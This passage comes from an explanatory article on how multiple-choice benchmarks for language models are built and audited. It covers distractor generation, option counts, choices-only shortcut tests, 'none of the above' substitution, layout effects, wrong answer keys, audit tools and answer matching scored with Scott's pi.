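2. A reviewer criticises the drafts, and the proposers revise them.
3. A selector keeps the three distractors that it judges hardest.
4. A checker scores the question from 1 to 5 for whether it has exactly one correct answer.
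5. If the score is below 4, a refiner rewrites the distractors, up to three times.

The team tested AutoConverter on MMMU, a benchmark of questions from exams and textbooks, by replacing the human-written distractors. Four models averaged 41.8% with the original distractors, 46.0% with distractors from a one-sentence prompt and 40.7% with AutoConverter's. When the team removed the checker and refiner, the models' average fell to 37.8%, but the questions' average correctness score also fell, from 4.69 to 4.28, so some of the extra difficulty probably came from questions with two right answers.

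One MMMU question asks what a painting focuses on, and the answer marked correct is Manifest Destiny, the belief that the United States was bound to expand across North America. AutoConverter generated "focus on the sublime in nature" as a distractor, with a note that this was "visually correct". A human writer had used nearly the same phrase. Someone who gave that answer to the open-ended version might well deserve some credit.

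A higher score from the checker makes a question more likely to be correct, but doesn't guarantee it. When people reviewed 2,400 converted questions, they judged 95% of those with a score of 5 to be correct, 84% of those with a 4, 63% of those with a 3 and 51% of those with a 2 or a 1. The refiner stops once a question scores 4, and about one in six questions with that score is faulty. Zhang and Su's team recommends keeping only questions that score 5. Better distractors wouldn't fix every error, because 59% came from wrong answers in the original datasets.

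### Working out where a mistake leads

In a calculation, a writer can choose a mistake first and then compute the answer it gives. AutoConverter did this for a triangle drawn in a circle, where AB is a diameter, AC is 8 inches, BC is 15 inches and the task is to find the radius. The triangle has a right angle at C, so AB is √(8² + 15²) = 17 inches and the radius is 8.5 inches. One distractor is 17, for a student who forgets to halve the diameter. Another is 23, for a student who adds AC and BC to get AB. But a student who made only that mistake would halve 23 and get 11.5, which isn't an option. They would realise from the missing option that something was wrong and try again, but they wouldn't get that warning in the open-ended version.

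It therefore helps to work out the answer that each mistake leads to. Suppose the stem is: "A cyclist rides 30 km to a lake at 10 km/h, rests for an hour and rides back at 30 km/h. What is the average speed?" The ride out takes three hours, the rest takes one and the ride back takes one. The cyclist covers 60 km in five hours, so the key is 12 km/h. Four possible mistakes each lead to a different distractor.

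| Distractor | Mistake | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 km/h | Forgetting the rest | 60 ÷ 4 |
| 20 km/h | Averaging the two speeds | (10 + 30) ÷ 2 |
| 6 km/h | Counting the distance one way only | 30 ÷ 5 |
| 10 km/h | Taking 30 km as the whole round trip | 30 ÷ (1.5 + 1 + 0.5) |

None of these equals 12 and no two are the same, so a program would accept them. A person should also check whether any of them is right on a fair reading of the stem, and 15 is, because many cyclists would take "average speed" to mean the average while riding. Changing the stem to ask for "the average speed for the whole trip, including the rest" makes 15 clearly wrong, but it also reminds everyone to count the rest, so fewer people will choose 15 by mistake.

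The writer has to repeat the check if the numbers change. If a new version leaves out the rest stop, the right answer becomes 15 km/h. Someone who misreads 30 km as the whole round trip now also gets 15, because halving the distance halves the time too, so this mistake no longer produces a wrong answer.

A wrong choice doesn't prove which mistake someone made, either. Forgetting the hour it takes to ride back also gives 60 ÷ 4 = 15, and a model that picks 15 may have made some other mistake and chosen the option nearest its answer.

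### Breaking a working program

With code, a writer can start from a correct function and put a bug in it. In the correct version of `largest`, `best` starts at `xs[0]`. Changing `>` to `<` makes the function return the smallest number, and changing `return best` to `return x` makes it return the last one. Changing `>` to `>=` looks just as much like a bug, but the function still returns the largest number. The only difference is that it also replaces `best` when it reaches an equal number. A writer who didn't notice this would write a question with two correct options.

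Running the altered function on test inputs catches most such cases. One wrong output proves that the distractor is wrong. A function that passes every test may be correct or may have a bug that the tests missed, so it is safer to discard it.

Distractors made by adding small bugs to a correct solution can also reveal the answer. If three distractors each change a different line of the same function, the correct version of every line appears in at least three of the four options. A reader can then find the correct option by choosing the most common version of each line, without understanding the code. Building some distractors from a second correct solution would make this trick less reliable.

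### Expert writers

Experts can draw on mistakes they have seen and notice when a distractor could be defended as correct. Balepur and colleagues recommend that experts follow educators' written rules, which require distractors to be wrong but not too easy to rule out. Even so, *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions via Large Language Models* (2024) found that some human-written distractors were placeholders that matched no common error. Some questions had only one or two plausible distractors, so a teacher who needs three will have to invent filler.

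### How many options to use

Many education researchers think three options are enough. In *Three Options Are Optimal for Multiple-Choice Items* (2005), which combined the results of 80 years of research, Michael Rodriguez recommended one correct answer and two plausible wrong ones because "in most cases, only three are feasible" (quoted in Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?*, 2018). Shorter questions also let an examiner ask more of them in the same time, and so cover more of the subject, without making the scores worse as measurements.

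*How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?* examined distractors in three testing programmes and found that questions seldom had more than three useful options. In *More Evidence in Favor of Three-Option Multiple-Choice Tests* (1993), psychology students did better on three-option questions than an earlier class did on four-option ones, even after correction for guessing. This evidence is weaker because the two classes contained different students.

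AI benchmarks have moved toward more answer options. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, started from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions, and used GPT-4 Turbo to raise the number of options to ten. They wanted to reduce lucky guesses, make shortcuts harder and separate models that had similar scores near the top. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by one point on MMLU and by nine on MMLU-Pro. Changing the wording of the instructions moved scores by about 2% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 4–5% on MMLU. But the team also removed 5,886 easy questions and added harder ones from other sources, so these differences can't be attributed to the extra options alone.

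Education researchers asked how to get the most from a limited amount of a student's time, and reading ten options uses up a lot of it. A model reads them almost instantly, and benchmark makers care more about noise from guessing. If a model guesses on 60 of 100 questions, as in the earlier example, guessing gives its chance-corrected score a standard deviation of √(60/(k − 1)) points with k options. That is about 5.5 points with three options, 4.5 with four and 2.6 with ten. A four-option test would need three times as many questions to be as precise as the ten-option one.

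This advantage disappears if the model can rule out the extra options. *SuperGPQA*'s instructions to models include a sample question about the power of a microwave oven that draws 2 amps at 120 volts. The key is 240 watts (120 × 2). Among the distractors, 60 comes from dividing instead of multiplying, and 480 from multiplying by 2 twice. No obvious mistake leads to 10, 150, 200, 300 or 360. A model that knows it must combine 120 and 2 in some simple way can discard all five, leaving a five-option question.

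Adding options also raises the chance that a second one is right. Wang's team had another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, look for distractors that might be correct, and experts reviewed the ones it flagged. They found 2,266 such distractors, mostly among the model-written ones. After the team removed them, 83% of the questions still had ten options.

*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest language-model equivalent to the education research. It analysed the answers of 189 models to 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks, with an average of 5.8 options per question. It counted a distractor as informative if it was the most likely choice for models at some level of ability. Newer benchmarks tended to have more informative distractors, and many averaged more than one per question. By this measure, only a small part of a ten-option list is informative, which is close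 to what researchers found in school tests. But the definition is strict, because a distractor that is never the most likely choice may still attract some guesses.

The number of options seems to matter less when a model works out the answer before looking for it in the list. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compared 5 options with 11 on problems from GSM8K, and found no significant difference for GPT-4o or the Llama models. Other models sometimes did better with five, and Gemma did so by more than 20 points in one version of the test. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) goes as far as 100 options to stop models from answering by elimination. That cuts the score from random guessing to 1%, though few questions can have 99 distractors worth considering. (In training the number matters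 for another reason, since *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) found that models did best when tested with as many options as they had trained on.)

### Relying on one generator

If a single model writes every wrong option in a benchmark, those options may share a certain length or phrasing throughout the test. A model taking the test can sometimes use that pattern to pick the correct answer without reading the question.

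A single generator also produces a limited range of errors. Zotos and colleagues had five language models write distractors for the same science questions and compared them with human-written ones. The models often wrote the same distractors as one another but seldom matched the human ones. The three Qwen models overlapped most, so using several sizes of one model adds little variety.

If none of the distractors matches a mistake that the tested model would make, the question becomes easier than its open-ended version, because the model won't find its wrong answer among the options and has to try again. The benchmark maker also loses information. Fei and colleagues estimated models' abilities using only the distractors they chose on questions they got wrong. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.943 with the ranking based on all the answers. Wrong choices can only be this informative if different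 distractors attract models of different abilities.

A single generator may still be good enough for ranking models. *D-GEN* (2025), which trained an open model to write distractors, reports that the ranking of 42 model configurations stayed consistent when its distractors replaced the original ones. Wang's team found that GPT-4 Turbo gained no advantage on MMLU-Pro from having written so many of the options. Neither result shows that scores would be the same with better distractors.

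Using several generators to write the distractors adds variety, but it can create a new clue if the key comes from a different source. In HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones. Balepur and colleagues say models can easily find the key from the options alone because of this mismatch, and they recommend producing the key and the distractors the same way. With a mixed set, one writer could reword all the options, including the key, but someone would then have to recheck that each distractor was wrong.

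## Testing whether the options give the answer away

Differences between human-written and machine-written options can give away the correct answer on thousands of questions, and a benchmark maker who reads a few dozen may not notice. It is more reliable to hide the question, remove the correct answer from the options or reorder them, and see how scores change. Someone also has to check that the answers marked correct are right, because errors there make the other results misleading too.

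### Hiding the stem

In a choices-only test, a model sees the options without the question and tries to pick the correct answer. Suppose the options are iron, copper, oxygen and zinc. Many people would guess oxygen because it is the only nonmetal, and they would often be right.

Chandak and colleagues ran a demanding version of this test in July 2025. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on option lists with the correct answer marked, so that it could learn any pattern that ran through a benchmark. They then tested it on unseen lists from the same benchmark. If a benchmark had no separate training questions, they trained the model on the lists from half of the test questions and tested it on the other half.

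| Benchmark | Options | Keys found without the stem | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51% | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 83% | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 87% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 93% | 0.91 |

Options-only accuracy is similar on MMLU (39%) and MMLU-Pro (41%), but random guessing gets 25% on the first and 10% on the second. Corrected for chance, the scores are (4 × 0.39 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.19 for MMLU and (10 × 0.41 − 1)/9 ≈ 0.34 for MMLU-Pro. By this measure, the options in the newer benchmark give away nearly twice as much, although its makers added options partly to make shortcuts harder.

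The likely cause is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote the six extra distractors. If the classifier could recognise all six by their style, and then did as well on the remaining four options as it did on MMLU, it would score 39%, close to the 41% it achieved. The match may be a coincidence, since the two benchmarks contain different questions, but it shows how six extra options can add almost no difficulty. Chandak's team also tested the classifier on a version of MMLU in which a language model had written every question and option, and it picked the correct answer 61% of the time.

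Other researchers made GoldenSwag by removing faulty questions from HellaSwag. When shown only the options, prompted models score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scored higher. Removing the questions that one model can guess from the options leaves any patterns that model missed. GoldenSwag still mixes human-written and machine-written endings, and a classifier trained on enough examples can learn to tell them apart.

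TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, has had a similar repair. Picking the odd one out solved many of its original four-option questions, and *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites a simple decision tree that scored almost 80% without reading the stems. The classifier scored 83% on the new version, which has one correct and one wrong option. Corrected for chance, that is 0.66, against about 0.73 for the decision tree on the original. The repair may have helped slightly, though the two methods are too different for a firm comparison.

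These figures all show that a program can learn to separate keys from distractors, but not that a model taking the test does so. The classifier was trained on option lists from the same benchmark with the keys marked. Without that training, Qwen3-4B identified only 23% of MMLU-Pro's keys, a chance-corrected score of 0.14. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that also sees the stem may not use such patterns.

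Raman's team prompted 27 models with the options but not the stems, and the order of the two benchmarks reversed. All except two Mistral models got less out of MMLU-Pro's options than out of MMLU's. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, got more out of MMLU-Pro's options than other models got out of MMLU's, so the problem may grow as models improve.

Benchmarks also differ greatly in how much their options give away. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) replaced every word of the stem with a blank marker and tested small open models. Accuracy fell from 83.4% to 26.7% on CommonsenseQA, close to chance, but only from 73.3% to 58.0% on HellaSwag, so the models could answer most HellaSwag questions without the words of the stem.

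Raman and colleagues included several sets that began as open-ended tasks, among them versions of GSM8K, MATH and program-output questions whose distractors came from models' real mistakes. Some models did worse than chance on such sets when shown only the options. A model that picks the most typical-looking answer may do badly there, because the distractors are plausible enough that other models gave them as answers. This is a reason for benchmark makers to collect real mistakes.

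### When a model works out the hidden question

A model can also answer correctly from the options alone by using knowledge that the question was meant to test. For example, someone who sees the options iron, copper, oxygen and zinc may guess that the question asks for a non-metal, but only if they know some chemistry. An earlier study of four open models, also led by Nishant Balepur, suggested that models were inferring the missing question in this way. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) looked for direct evidence of this in the reasoning that models write out.

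Twelve models answered 1,000 questions from each of ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA, both with the question stem and with only the answer options. Every model beat chance on the options alone, with GPT-5 reaching 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason first raised accuracy significantly in 25 of 36 cases when they saw the whole question, but in only 15 of 36 when they saw just the options. If reasoning mainly helped models find giveaways in the options, it should have helped more without the stem.

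The researchers then sorted 180 samples of the models' written reasoning by strategy. Some models used crude cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Others recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed what the question had been. When a model guessed the question and then chose the correct answer, its guess had the same meaning as the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose a wrong answer.

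These numbers weaken the claim that a question must be faulty if a model can answer it from the choices alone, but they have other possible explanations. A model may have remembered the question from its training data. No guess repeated a question stem word for word, which makes simple recall less likely but doesn't rule it out. A model's written reasoning can also omit the real reason for its answer, although these examples passed three standard checks for that.

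Inferring the question from the answer options, however cleverly, is a problem if the benchmark is meant to stand in for an open-ended task, which has no options.

A question writer can sometimes remove a crude cue with a small edit. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat) and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, and the model then chose the glass bottle.

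Cho, So and Lee (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, change the scoring instead. Their score, Normalized Probability Shift by the Question, measures how much the stem changes the model's preference among the options. In a simplified example, adding the stem raises one option's probability from 50% to 55% and another's from 10% to 35%. Ordinary scoring records the first as the model's answer, whereas a score based on the change selects the second. They found that their score stayed stable when they altered the options, while ordinary probability scores were affected by superficial features. The method needs the model's probabilities, so it can't be used with a system that returns only text.

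### Replacing the key with "none of the above"

Another test replaces the correct answer with "none of the above". A model that has worked out the answer should choose that option, while one that merely picks the most plausible option will choose a distractor.

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with questions from MMLU-Pro and MMMU. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 22.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 81.0% to 54.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 87.3% to 70.1% for GPT-5 mini. On MMMU, four models each lost 8 to 10 points.

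GPT-4.1 answered 78.7% of the same MMLU-Pro questions correctly with no options, yet it often failed to choose "none of the above" when the correct answer was missing from the options. Most of its 26-point drop therefore can't come from questions where it hadn't known the answer and had relied on elimination.

In one of the team's examples, a picture shows a forest, and the options are a shopping mall, a street, a home and "none of the above". A small Qwen model correctly described the forest and rejected the first three options. It then rejected "none of the above" too, because the picture could be identified as a forest, and answered "home".

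On MMMU, four open models gave answers that contradicted their own written reasoning in 12–22% of the cases examined with the original options, and in 47–64% after the key was removed. These rates cover only questions that a model got right originally and wrong afterwards, so they don't describe the whole benchmark. But they show that many of the new errors happened after the model had found the answer.

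Liu's team also suspected memorisation, because models often chose the letter of the correct answer in the original question. On MMMU they did so 31–43% of the time, which is weak evidence because, with four options, picking at random among the distractors would give about 25%. On MMLU-Pro the rates were 29–36%, while random picking among ten options would give about 10%. Memory of the published test could explain that gap, but so could a general preference for certain letters.

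If "none of the above" is correct every time, a model can score 100% by always choosing it. Raman and colleagues avoided this by making it correct as often as any other option. With k options, it replaced the correct answer in 1/k of the questions and a random wrong answer in the rest. They could then measure two failures, choosing it too rarely and choosing it too often.

When "none of the above" was the correct answer, DeepSeek R1 70B chose it 58% of the time (its recall), and 85% of its "none of the above" choices were correct (its precision). When a correct option was listed, the model chose "none of the above" on only 6% of questions. Raman's team concluded that the model had no bias toward the phrase and used it selectively, when its own result matched none of the listed options. Other models were less accurate. Gemma 3 27B had a recall of 27% and a precision of 39%, and the reasoning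 model QwQ 32B had 36% and 21%.

If a model's recall is 58%, some of the other 42% may be cases where it worked out a wrong answer, found it among the distractors and chose it without eliminating the other options. To separate such mistakes from guessing, a tester would have to compare each choice with the same model's open-ended answer.

Models may also avoid the phrase itself because it is strange. When Song and Park replaced the key with an option reading "No Answer", small models scored 17.1% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Ignorance alone can't explain a score below chance, so the models must have avoided the new option. Wang, Zhao and colleagues offer one reason in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*. If a model selects the least bad option without checking whether any is right, it may choose a concrete distractor over a phrase that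 describes nothing.

The options can also lead models away from the answer. When Raman's team hid the question and included "none of the above" among the options, reasoning models chose it 55.8% of the time and other models 30.1%, although it was correct in only 25% of cases. The reasoning models' working suggested that they took the task for a trick question and thought "none of the above" was the usual answer to such questions.

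The drop in accuracy when "none of the above" replaces the keyed answer reflects lost help from the options, reluctance to choose an unusual option, and ordinary mistakes. It is most informative for a model known to use "none of the above" well on other questions. The test also fails if the key was wrong, because the real answer is still in the list and a model that chooses it is marked wrong.

### Changing the order and the layout

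The order of the options shouldn't affect the answer, so a tester can ask the same question in several orders to see whether a model favours certain positions. With four options, the tester can rotate the list so that the correct answer appears once in each position. A model that always answers A is then right in exactly one of the four orders. If the tester gives credit only when all four answers are correct, random guessing succeeds once in 256 attempts (4⁴).

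The order of the options still affects some models' answers. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested two versions of a model called Jev on each question with the options in eight different orders. The two versions changed their answer at least once on more than 40% of the questions. Answers that stayed the same were more accurate, but about 37% of them were still wrong, compared with 18–22% for the ordinary language models tested.

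Choosing the same answer when the options are reordered is limited evidence of knowledge, because reordering them doesn't change what they say. If oxygen is the only non-metal listed, a model that picks it for that reason will pick it in any order, even if the question asks which metal rusts and oxygen is therefore wrong.

The layout of the options can affect results even after the tester controls for their order. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models on five sets of questions about images. They labelled the options in four ways (such as A, a, 1 or I), used four kinds of punctuation after the label, and separated the options with line breaks, commas or semicolons. This gave 48 layouts (4 × 4 × 3) with the same content. They rotated the options within each layout to cancel out preferences for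 a position.

Rankings often changed. In the most extreme case, the model LLaVA-OV moved from second-last to first, and its accuracy changed by nearly 50 points, when the researchers switched from lowercase letters in brackets to capital letters with dots. On two of the five sets, the best model stayed first in every layout, so a bad layout doesn't always hide large differences in ability.

Part of the cause is the program that cuts text into chunks, called tokens, before a model receives it. Some of these programs join an opening bracket and a letter into a single token, so the model has to answer "A" although the token "A" never appeared in the question. Several models did worse with layouts that caused this. Gemma 3, whose program always keeps the letter separate, varied least.

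Accuracy did not always vary less for larger models. On one image benchmark, the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL varied by less than 3 points across the 48 layouts. The 7-billion-parameter version varied by 9 points and scored higher than the larger one in 7 layouts. The larger version of Gemma 3 varied more than the smaller one, by about 6 points compared with 4. The accuracy of GPT-5.2 mini ranged from 67.6% to 71.8%. A lead of two or three points in a single layout is therefore poor evidence that one model is better.

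Findings of this kind can also go out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published claims about language models on 20 models released up to September 2026. They classed 44% as expired and another 34% as weakened. Many of the expired claims were about failures that newer models no longer make, so a layout test is worth rerunning on the models being compared.

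### Checking the key

A choices-only test can't reveal that the recorded answer is wrong. In the best-known human check of MMLU, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had experts review questions and produced a corrected set called MMLU-Redux. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed. Some questions lacked necessary context. For others, the source had the right answer, but someone had copied the wrong letter into MMLU.

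Expert review of a whole benchmark is expensive. Truong notes in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 fields. It is cheaper to have people examine only the questions where strong models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key. SuperGPQA's makers used a similar approach.

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a preprint, dated 1 December 2026, in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 of these, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The researchers could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all of them. The models' shared answer was correct in 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct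 option and one had a different correct answer.

One disputed question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is scored as wrong. The models are right, because the purchase adds as much to domestic spending as it subtracts from net exports.

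The method raised few false alarms but missed many errors. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 85 of the keys in the sample. The models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the original keys, so searching for unanimous disagreement would have missed the other 51, or 60%. Yue and Vance found another 29 errors that the earlier review hadn't covered, bringing the total to at least 114 wrong keys, about 2% of the sample. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore score at most about 98%, and a small lead near the top of the scale could come from agreeing with the wrong keys.

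When models unanimously disagree with an answer key, their disagreement is weaker evidence of an error on harder questions. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and the models unanimously disagree with 40% of those, as they did with the known errors in MMLU. If they also share a wrong answer on 0.1% of the questions with correct keys, 89% of the flagged keys will be wrong. If shared mistakes rise to 5%, as they might on very hard questions, only 14% of the flagged keys will be wrong.

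Models share mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that when two models both answered a question wrong in MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time. Unrelated errors would have matched 26–27% of the time. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers agreed on 29% of the questions in a very hard medical benchmark, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong according to the answer key. On MedQA, an easier medical benchmark, 13.4% of unanimous answers were wrong.

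Reviews of flagged questions have produced more mixed results than the MMLU study. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) examined three doubtful questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. It found independent evidence that the answer key was wrong for one. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice. *From Small to Large* (2026) examined 107 medical questions that 12 models all missed and judged 65 of the keys to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous, but no clinician checked those judgements.

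The same paper examined 445 questions on which its four leading models disagreed with each other, and questioned the answer key for 60 of them. Questions that divide the models matter most for ranking, since a question that every model misses lowers all the scores equally. Searching only for questions where every model disagrees with the key would miss them.

Official examinations can have very reliable answer keys. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) compared questions that Taiwanese examiners had reused in different years and found that the keys agreed 99.91% of the time. The true error rate could be higher, because examiners may have repeated the same mistake. Still, the high agreement suggests that many of the errors in AI benchmarks come from collecting and converting questions, and are avoidable.

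### Automated audits

Two tools from 2026 try to automate parts of this work. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to flag questions for human review. It searches the web for copies of each question, looks for shortcuts in the options, and applies 19 rules from education, such as that a question should have exactly one right answer and that every option should fit the grammar of the stem.

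BenchMarker looks for shortcuts by having three models pick an answer from the options alone and then guess the question. If they pick the correct answer but guess the wrong question, the tool reports a shortcut. On TruthfulQA, models picked the correct answer from the options on 83% of questions, but the tool counted only 6% as shortcuts after excluding cases where the models had worked out the question. This rule can mistake a lucky guess for a shortcut, and it can miss a model that picks the odd one out and then invents a question that fits.

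The team compared the tool's verdicts with 8,042 human judgements using kappa, a measure that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The best models reached 0.61 for shortcuts and 0.44 for copies on the web. For writing errors, they reached 0.53 on AI benchmarks but only 0.33 on student exams. These values are high enough for comparing benchmarks, but too low for deleting questions without a human check.

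BenchMarker flagged at least two writing errors in every HellaSwag question it examined, and far fewer in benchmarks made from student exams. Removing questions with two or more writing errors shifted some of the ten models tested by up to two places in the ranking, more than removing the same number of questions at random. Removing questions with shortcuts, where the options give the answer away, left the ranking unchanged. Badly written questions therefore seem to affect the ranking of these models more than shortcuts do.

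The audit also found new faults in repaired benchmarks. It flagged 22% of MMLU-Pro questions for having a distractor that was actually correct, up from 10% in MMLU. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but a model-written distractor, "does not change", is also correct. The share of questions with several right answers fell from 18% in HellaSwag to 4% in GoldenSwag, but the share with inconsistent grammar rose from 68% to 79%.

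Song and Park's tool replaces all of a question's distractors with city names, which should make the key obvious, and flags the questions that models still get wrong. Small models failed on 30 of 4,000 questions, 1,000 from each of four benchmarks. Human reviewers found that the replacement itself had caused 21 of these failures. For example, if a question asks which item is *not* a mammal, every city is a correct answer. The other nine questions had possible faults, including three wrong keys and a file error that had turned fractions into dates.

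For 373 of the MMLU questions, the researchers compared the flags with the expert labels in MMLU-Redux, which marked nine questions as flawed. The city-name test flagged two of the nine and no others. Adding a language-model classifier raised the number of flags to 11, of which four were correct. Nine flawed questions are too few to estimate the test's accuracy precisely, with or without the classifier.

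The city-name test can catch a wrong key only if the key is so unsuitable that a model would choose a city instead. If the options for the question about imports were the recorded answer and three cities, nearly any model would choose the recorded answer, even if it were wrong, because no other option mentions the economy.

The "probability landscape" in the title of Song and Park's paper is a separate measurement. For each question, it records how much probability the model gives its top option and how evenly it spreads the rest over the others. The evenness score is 1 if the other options share the rest equally and 0 if one of them gets all of it. Different models gave almost unrelated values for the same question, so a low score isn't reliable evidence that most of the question's distractors are useless, and the researchers use the measure only to compare whole benchmarks.

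Finding a fault is easier than fixing it automatically. The BenchMarker team asked three language models to rewrite TruthfulQA questions and told them which errors the tool had found. The share of questions with two or more writing errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new error.

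## Grading the open-ended version against a reference answer

Deleting the options removes every clue in them, including clues that no audit has found. It also removes the answer letters that made checking easy, so the checker has to decide whether "they are all kinds of energy" means the same as "energy". Comparing the text doesn't work well. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, people regraded models' answers to factual questions and found that text comparison had greatly underestimated every model. The score of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, rose by nearly 60%. Answer matching leaves the decision to a second language model, the matcher, which is given the recorded answer.

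### How answer matching works

To convert a multiple-choice question for answer matching, a benchmark maker takes these steps:

1. Delete the options, but keep the key as the reference answer.
2. Check that the stem still makes sense and has only one correct answer. If it doesn't, drop or rewrite the question.
3. Give the tested model the stem alone and collect its final answer.
4. Give the matcher the stem, the reference and the model's answer, and ask whether the two answers match.

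Chandak and colleagues instruct their matcher to pass an answer that contains at least as much information as the reference. "Labrador" passes when the reference is "dog", but not the reverse. A number passes if it is within 1% of the reference, so for the cyclist's average speed of 12 km/h, 12.1 would pass and 12.2 would fail. Applied literally to dates, this rule would also accept 1937 for 1949, so a question about a year needs an exact match. Chandak and colleagues also tell the matcher not to judge whether the answer is true.

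### Scott's pi

Researchers test a matcher by comparing its verdicts with trusted ones, such as a careful person's. The simplest measure is the share of answers on which the two agree, but it can make a bad matcher look good. If 70% of a model's answers are right, a matcher that passes everything will be correct 70% of the time. Guessing also raises the score. A matcher that can judge 60% of the answers and guesses at random on the rest will be correct on about 80%.

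Chandak and colleagues therefore use Scott's pi (π), which corrects for agreement by chance:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ).

Pₒ is the share of answers on which the two graders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. If m is the average of their pass rates, then Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)², the probability that two graders agree when each passes answers at random at rate m. π is 1 when the graders always agree, and 0 or less when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

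Suppose a person passes 70 of 100 answers, and three automatic graders mark the same 100.

| Grader | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Agreement | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful matcher | 65 of 70 | 5 of 30 | 90% | 0.76 |
| Lenient judge | 70 of 70 | 20 of 30 | 80% | 0.38 |
| Passes everything | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70% | −0.18 |

The careful matcher and the person each pass 70 answers, so m is 0.7 and Pₑ is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. That gives π = (0.90 − 0.58)/0.42 ≈ 0.76. The lenient judge passes 90, which raises m to 0.8 and Pₑ to 0.68, so π is 0.12/0.32 ≈ 0.38. The judge's agreement with the person is ten points lower than the matcher's, but its π is about half as large.

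Cohen's kappa, which the BenchMarker team used, calculates chance agreement from each grader's own pass rate, while π uses the average of the two rates. Kappa therefore gives a higher score than π when one grader is much more lenient than the other. For example, the grader that passes everything gets a kappa of 0. Chandak's team preferred π because of this difference.

### Six ways to grade the same mathematics problems

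Mathematics is good for testing graders because a program can determine the true grade by checking whether two expressions are equal. Chandak and colleagues had the small model Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest problems in MATH, scored it in six ways, and compared the results with the program's grades. For the multiple-choice scores, they used the version of MATH whose wrong options came from models' real mistakes.

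| Method | π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a small Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as a judge without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Likelihood scoring | 0.07 |

In likelihood scoring, the model receives only the question, without the options, and a program picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The model never works through the problem, which may be why the results are almost unrelated to whether it can solve it.

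Having a reference answer matters far more than the size of the grader. A model of 1.7 billion parameters graded almost perfectly with the reference answer, much better than a model nearly 400 times larger that graded without it.

When the model judged each option separately, it scored about 50%, close to its score of about 52% under answer matching. But with pass rates near one half, a π of 0.43 means that the verdicts agreed with the true grades on only about 72% of the problems. The overall score was about right because the wrong passes and wrong fails nearly cancelled out. This method may be good enough for estimating a model's accuracy, but it doesn't show which problems the model can solve. The errors of ordinary multiple choice were less balanced, and in 85% of them the model picked the correct option but couldn't produce the answer.

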